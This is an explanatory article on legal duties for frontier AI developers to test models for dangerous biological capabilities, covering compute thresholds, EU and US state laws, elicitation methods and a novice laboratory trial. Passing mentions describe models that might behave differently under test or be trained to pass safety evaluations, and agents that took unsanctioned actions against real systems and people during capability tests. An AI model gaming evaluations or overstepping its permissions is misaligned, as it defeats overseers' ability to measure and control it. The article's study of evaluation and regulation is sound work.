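# Developer duties to test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the difficulty of regulating black-box behaviour

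## What a duty to test for dangerous capabilities is, and why models are called black boxes

A duty to test for dangerous capabilities is a legal obligation on companies that develop frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies must assess whether a model could contribute to mass harm, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon, and document what they find. The European Union, California and a few other jurisdictions have enacted versions of this duty since 2024. All of them depend on tests of behaviour, because nobody can yet determine what a model will or will not do by inspecting it.

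Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, went through such an assessment in the summer of 2026, when it had to decide whether a newly trained model could help a novice make a pathogen. Its safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, sets a capability threshold for this case, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model, gives mixed results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long exercises in planning the acquisition of a virus, a little above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On another exercise, which called for DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene-synthesis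 companies and still assemble into a virus, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passed the threshold, and applied the safeguards as if it did.

Those scores measure capability, which is what a model is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. The same tests show why a developer has to distinguish the two. Refusals lowered the scores, so Anthropic took several of them from an earlier version with the harmlessness safeguards removed. A refusal is reassuring evidence about propensity, but it is little evidence of what someone could extract after finding a way around it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential statement of the distinction, proposed as a rule of thumb treating a model as highly dangerous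 if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses them or that the model itself applies them harmfully.

A model's risk depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, as well as on its capabilities. Anthropic released one model in two configurations with identical weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). Claude Fable 5.1 went to the public with filters that block hazardous biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted researchers and organisations with looser filters. Both have the same capabilities, but the chance that a malicious novice can use them differs. Safeguards can also change when the model does not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how an earlier model, Fable 5, launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's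 biology safeguards* that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred virology and toxicology.

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other resources, and a model's high test scores do not guarantee it. Frontier models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols when a randomised trial put 153 novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The models in that trial are well behind today's, so the result is poor evidence about current uplift. It is better evidence that developers need to test separately whether a high-scoring model helps people cause harm.

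### What a law adds to a company's own choice

A developer can do all this without being legally required to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, no American or European statute yet required it to test whether the model could help people with weapons. Anthropic still switched on stricter protections, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents this as erring on the side of caution, under a policy that let the company apply a higher standard even when it was not sure the model needed it.

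Anthropic made this cautious decision alone. It had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results, and it was free to rewrite the policy. Such judgments have since become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the same verdict on the November successor but objected to how Anthropic reached it. Mowshowitz argued that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, without ever having stated what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

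A statute removes a developer's option not to test, or to test without disclosing the results, and it binds less careful competitors too. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before it deploys a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to check their claims. Companies still set their own thresholds, so Mowshowitz's objection still applies when testing is compulsory, although outsiders have more material with which to press it.

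### How training produces abilities nobody wrote

Ordinary software follows instructions written by programmers, so an inspector who wants to know whether it can perform some function can look for the instructions that perform it. A language model is instead a trained neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a vast number of adjustable weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer feeds in text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigned probability *p* to the actual next token, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and very large when *p* is tiny. An algorithm calculates which direction to nudge each weight to reduce the penalty, nudges them all, and moves on to more text. After an enormous number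 of repetitions, the network predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

People write the program that runs this loop, but the algorithm sets the weights that produce the model's behaviour. Nothing in the program is specific to pathogens, but if the text includes virology, the algorithm keeps whatever arrangement of weights helps predict it, because that lowers the penalty. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, developers can therefore end up with a model skilled in weapons design without trying to.

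Developers also cannot predict a model's skills from the size of its training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but that particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can appear abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, since some may be artefacts of how people score the tests. Either way, developers cannot use a forecast of average performance to predict whether the next model can troubleshoot a virus culture.

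### Two senses of "black box"

People who call a model a black box may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

The first concerns access. Most outsiders can only send a commercial model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this black-box access with white-box access, which covers the weights, the internal activity while the model runs, and the freedom to train the model further. It adds outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor with only black-box access cannot retrain a model to see whether a dormant ability surfaces, or tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter in front of it. When Casper and colleagues wrote the paper, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied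 on black-box access, as far as the public knew.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because querying a system yields concrete evidence about the system itself and not about a description of it. The results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice for the inputs the auditor tried, provided the model does not behave differently under test, a possibility Shevlane and colleagues had already raised. The paper goes too far when it calls the results guaranteed to be faithful.

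In the other sense of the phrase, a model is a black box even to its developer. The developer has every weight and can record every internal calculation, but still cannot work out from those numbers whether the model will help a novice carry out a synthesis. Anthropic was uncertain over its biological threshold even though no one had better access to the model, and it reached its conclusion through expert trials and scored exercises. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation eventually to look at mechanisms as well as behaviour, but they described reading a model's goals from its internals as an ambition. Interpretability research has advanced since then, but it cannot yet certify that a model lacks a capability.

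A legislature can fix the lack of access by ordering developers to let inspectors in, but it cannot fix the lack of understanding this way. Google confused the two problems in 2021 when, lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right, because source code reveals little about behaviour that depends on the model's weights. But access to the weights lets auditors run stronger tests even when they cannot interpret the weights, so the difficulty of understanding a model's internals does not justify keeping inspectors out.

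### The comparison with aircraft and drugs

Governments already require proof of safety for dangerous products, and both 2023 papers cite this precedent. Anderljung and colleagues discuss requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them, by analogy with air travel, nuclear and other power generation, banking and medicines.

Aircraft certification starts from a specification. Engineers can state in numbers what a wing must withstand, and the rules for airliners generally require the structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Decades of accident investigation have catalogued failures such as metal fatigue and birds being sucked into engines, and there is a test for each. Every aircraft built must match the approved design, and significant modifications need new approval.

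Drug approval looks more like model testing. Regulators sometimes approve a medicine whose mechanism nobody fully understands, based on trials that observe its effects on patients. This is a black-box test in the second sense. It is tolerable because the trial supports a narrow claim about one compound, at stated doses, for a stated condition, and because patients do not try to make the compound poisonous.

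A general-purpose model has no comparable statement of what it is for. Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test for everything such a model might do well, and noted that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on a context the developer never sees. People keep finding new failures, some of them by deliberately looking. Years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, a user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction.

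A model's capabilities also change after testing. Customers train models further on their own data and connect them to search engines and other software. Sometimes a better prompt is enough to improve results. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. An assessment made on release day would have understated what people could soon do with the same weights.

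The precedents are still of some use. Anderljung and colleagues point out that American regulators give experimental aircraft a special certificate, which lets them fly under restrictions before their makers have proved them safe. Conventional products can also defeat their tests. Shevlane and colleagues compare Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test, with a developer that trains a model to pass its safety evaluations.

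### From proposals to statutes

Both 2023 papers had authors at companies that a testing duty would apply to, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May, Shevlane and colleagues urged policymakers to mandate external audits of highly capable models and to make evaluations for extreme risks part of deployment regulation. They also warned against relying too heavily on evaluation, which they called necessary but insufficient. In July, Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller regime of safety standards, reporting to government and enforcement, which could include licensing. They acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and cautioned that acting too early could entrench immature rules. In a footnote, they suggested 10^26 computational operations in training as a workable proxy, perhaps more than any model had used until then.

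In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used that number as the provisional reporting threshold for most large models. The order required developers of the models it covered to share their safety test results with the federal government, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for evaluating harmful capabilities. It did not specify any test result at which a developer had to stop. Any later president could revoke the order, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

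At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments carried no penalties. By that summer, the idea of making such commitments binding was familiar enough that *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, gave evaluation for dangerous capabilities as its first example of what a regulator might require.

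California's legislature tried to go much further with Senate Bill 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely before they began training a covered model. It would also have required annual audits by independent third parties and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also convened a group of experts, whose report first outlined the "trust but verify" approach.

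The European Union had by then adopted its AI Act, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The following month, Newsom signed SB 53, the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. It kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and dropped the shutdown mandate, the rules on training and the compulsory audits. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

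## Which developers and models are covered, and when the duty applies

A law that requires dangerous-capability tests has to identify the developers it covers before anyone has run a test. If the duty applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to test its model to learn whether the duty applied. The European Union, several US states and South Korea avoid this problem by using training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate that number when it reserves the chips, months before there is a model to test.

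Training computation also correlates loosely with ability. The European Commission favours this measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that the number is an imperfect proxy and may change its approach.

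### Estimating the computation

For most language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The six comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A developer planning a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens therefore expects to use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is almost ten times the EU's line of 10^25 and 4% short of California's, which is 10^26. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.

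The developer can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them would finish the example run in 90 days.

The European Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error. The example model's true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 12.5 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it extends on both sides of California's. Developers also have to decide which computation to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even discarded samples, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

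### The triggers compared

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. Above 10^23 operations, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must provide some documentation. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it.

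Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's guidelines rule out the most obvious argument, that the company's safeguards make the model safe. The provider must comply while the Commission considers any other argument. The legal definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, so a model just above the threshold should become easier to exempt as those models improve.

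California set its compute threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys one. Only a "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must also have a safety framework. Developers assess catastrophic risk under that framework, so in practice the revenue test largely determines which developers must do so.

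New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at universities. Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and some duties follow a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a decree and applies its duty to AI systems, the products companies build on models.

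State legislators have also tried tests based on spending. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these tests with the enacted laws.

| Law or bill | Status | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties |
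| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26 | None |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | 10^26 | $500 million revenue |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | None | $5 million of computing on the model and $100 million on all models in 12 months |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million of computing on the model |

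The gap between the European and American compute thresholds matters most for companies just behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, took 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations. A model of that size is subject to a testing duty in the EU but not in California. Few other governments have a rule that would cover it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the jurisdictions it studied, which host no frontier developer, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

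### How many models are above the lines

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed each threshold, because developers often do not publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it suspects are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch's data for a newer count and found three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

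These estimates are uncertain. When Epoch infers a model's computation from its benchmark scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. CSIS counts GPT-4.5 as above 10^26, but Epoch lists it at 6.4 × 10^25. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few, since Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, and neither count includes the leading models of late 2026.

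The number of models above the compute thresholds is likely to grow, but how quickly is less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models will therefore cover many models well behind them unless it is raised.

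The Commission can change the EU threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

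### Where computation misleads

As the EU's threshold gets older, developers also learn to train capable models with less computation. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold. But in Epoch's accuracy check, its benchmark scores were what Epoch would have expected from a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

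Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap. Suppose the example model, with 4 × 10^11 parameters, generates 10^12 tokens of training text. The developer mixes this with other material and trains a small model of 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens in all. Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the small model takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.4 × 10^24, about a seventh of the EU's threshold, yet the small model may have much of the large one's capability. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate the text if the text stays private, but not the 9.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model.

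An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. Legislators removed the clause, and CSIS suggests they did so because some other technique could produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would not cover.

Developers can also get better answers from the same weights by letting the model reason at length before it answers. The training thresholds do not count this computation because it happens when people use the model. Because longer reasoning can raise test scores, Epoch AI declined to use them to infer how much computation went into training OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The computing capacity available for this is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6 times.

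The tools that customers connect to a finished model also raise its capabilities without adding to its training compute. The Commission seems aware of this, since it advises providers who contest their classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to size thresholds, warning that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so. Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none, which supports part of his concern, since a specialised model that designed pathogens could well fall below every threshold in the table.

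The case for using computation as the threshold is modest, because the threshold only has to determine who must test. Testing can then show that a covered model is harmless, but it can't correct the omission of a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody has to test that model.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

A capability trigger would match the concern better. The EU's law formally uses one, since computation only creates a presumption that a model has the relevant capabilities, and the Commission may add benchmarks. Used alone, though, a capability trigger would bring back the original problem of every small developer paying for tests to learn whether it was covered. It would also give a company that wanted to avoid being covered a reason to test weakly.

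Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test spares start-ups, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape most of California's duties, however capable its model was. A spending test would catch that company. Michigan's version, which counts a year's spending on computing, would also catch a developer that runs hundreds of costly experiments and then a cheap final training run. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had in mind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose reported cost of about $6 million left out much of the earlier work. Any dollar threshold weakens as computing gets cheaper, because the same sum buys a more capable model each year.

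A regulator can cover a small but dangerous model directly by designating it. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But this takes time and expertise. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so officials first have to notice the model and build a case, and by then people may have downloaded its weights. California legislators considered and dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general could have proposed covering smaller developers, but only new legislation could have extended the law to them. As Gluck notes, California now relies on a state department to recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York gives its regulator power to make rules.

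### From the training run to later changes

The EU's duties start earliest. Before the main training run, a provider should estimate how much computation training will use, and it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission treats that run as the start of the model's lifecycle and expects the provider to assess risk continuously from the start of the run, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

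In the American states, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model. The public report is due much later. California and New York require it before or at deployment, so a developer can publish its risk assessment and release the model at the same time, leaving outsiders no time to object. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, describes reports due before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

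Later training can bring a model within the law, because all three state laws add the operations it uses to those of the original run. If the developer of the example model used another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The laws are less clear about a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model when that model is already above 10^26. Read literally, they could make that company a frontier developer too, though without a large developer's revenue its duties would go little beyond the basic report. Large developers decide what counts as a substantial modification of their own models, and must explain in their frameworks how they decide.

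Under the EU's rules, a model still counts as the same model when its provider trains it further. Another company takes on the duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original computation, or 3.2 × 10^25 operations for the example model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that computation. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones in its own risk assessment.

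### Use inside the company

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. California's statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not trigger the public report.

This has become the contested point because some of the worst risks do not depend on release. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that acts on its own can do damage from inside the company. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed in July 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Internal use is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had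 recently been doubling about every month. And if the main duties apply only at release, a developer can postpone them by using its strongest model only internally.

Developers can reasonably reply that release happens on a specific date, whereas internal use begins gradually as researchers try out one partly trained version after another. A full assessment before each trial would slow research, including safety research, and reports on unreleased models could expose trade secrets.

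The California, New York and Illinois laws require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, and Gluck finds New York's reporting rules essentially the same. None of the three laws requires a developer to finish testing a model before its staff start using it, so a company could rely on a new model for weeks before reporting it to the state.

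EU law is less settled. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission nevertheless treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that decides customers' refund claims would probably be covered. A developer could argue that a model that only helps its researchers build the next one is not covered, however capable it is. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether that argument is right.

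## How a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities

A developer that has to test its model must first turn the broad worry that the model could help someone cause mass harm into tasks that can be scored. The developer describes a path to harm, identifies the steps where a model could help, and sets a capability threshold. It then picks safe tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, gets the best performance it can from the model, compares that with what people achieve, and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. Developers have taken this procedure furthest in biology, and Anthropic's tests of its recent models show how it works in practice.

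### From a path to harm to a scored task

Carrying out an attack with a biological weapon roughly involves choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing it, and releasing it. This work takes knowledge and skill and can fail at many points, so Anthropic tests whether a model can help someone through a long sequence of such steps, not just whether it will answer one dangerous question.

Some of those points matter far more than others. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The novice's chance of completing the whole plan is 0.9^4 × 0.05, or about 3.3%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise that chance to only 5%, while a model that doubled the chance of completing the hard step would raise it to about 6.6%. A test built around the easy steps could therefore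 produce high scores that are a poor measure of risk.

The threshold determines whose performance the developer measures. Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower one, CB-1, is the threshold for known weapons described earlier, and testing for it means measuring how much a model helps people with basic training. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if, from a weapon's design through to its use, the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Testing for CB-2 therefore means comparing the model with specialists at that level.

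Anthropic has reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, the earlier version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. The new threshold, replacing a world-leading specialist, sounds harder to reach than the earlier one, assisting a team that already has experts, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

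A developer cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it needs substitute tasks that require similar skills. Researchers may have people produce a harmless virus, or plan a defence against a crop disease rather than an attack with one. The results are useful only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real task. Anthropic is retiring the DNA-screening exercise from its biology tests because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. The exercise's automatic grader can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

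### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A developer that puts in too little effort will underestimate what a determined user could later get the same model to do. To improve the model's performance, the developer can give it web search and other software, let it reason for longer, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try repeatedly.

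Giving a model more attempts can by itself change a test result. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That figure matters when the user can tell which attempt worked. Someone attacking software finds out immediately, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before noticing the fault.

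A developer also has to remove the model's refusals, so Anthropic ran many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks harmlessness safeguards. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the hazardous biology tasks, although Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions much.

The gap between weak and strong elicitation can be very large. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that the step-by-step prompting mentioned earlier raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much more training computation would have the same effect as each of a range of such improvements. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase,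 and some more than twentyfold, though the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Those results come from much older models and mostly harmless tasks. Current models already reason step by step, so the same trick would help much less today. When Anthropic recently updated one of its virology tests to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. These shifts were far smaller than the earlier ones, but they reversed the order of the two models, so a difference of a few points between models tested in different ways means very little.

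A developer can't test for techniques that nobody has thought of yet, so it has to leave a margin between the score it measures and the level it considers dangerous.

### Written tests of virology

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure the practical knowledge that virologists learn from laboratory work. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the test's 322 questions. Each presents a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts checked the questions, and the answers are meant to be hard to find by searching the web.

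Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats any score at or above that level as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, more than two and a half times as high. The experts scored low because the questions are deliberately difficult and specialised, and expertise in one area of virology is of limited help in another.

Developers do not all run the same version of the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, covers only the questions without images. It states that the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, so its score is based on the remaining 107. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset. The report cautions that its results cannot be used to judge performance on the complete test. Anyone comparing two developers' VCT scores needs to check which questions each one used.

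A developer can run the same written test on every version of a model and compare the results. But the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it gives the model well-posed questions written by experts. A novice in a laboratory may not know that anything has gone wrong, or be able to describe it.

### The laboratory trial

The randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices directly. Hong and colleagues ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety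 filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

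| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Three central tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

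A ratio of 1 means the models made no difference. Only four people with models and five without completed the central tasks, so the interval around the main result is wide enough to include both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and more than a doubling of it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

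The models of mid-2025 seem to have helped people get further, but the benefit was probably small. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through, and that group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks, shown in the last two rows of the table. It suggests a modest benefit, and that an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely.

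### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The written scores and the laboratory results differ partly because novices struggled to use the information the models could provide. They could not always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In the DNA task, participants with models sent in their first orders sooner, but the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, so these orders were right about as often as those from participants without models.

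Some of the difficulty was also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial may understate what users could do if they were more practised or had software to guide them through the work. It may also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

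The trial is an even weaker guide to current models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since become much better at handling genetic sequences, which was one of the participants' main difficulties.

A later trial on virology protocols gave similar evidence. According to notes on jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, a public wiki, people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the first half of 2026. Better protocols do not improve anyone's laboratory skills, so this trial does not replace the laboratory trial, but it suggests that the benefit to novices has grown since the summer of 2025.

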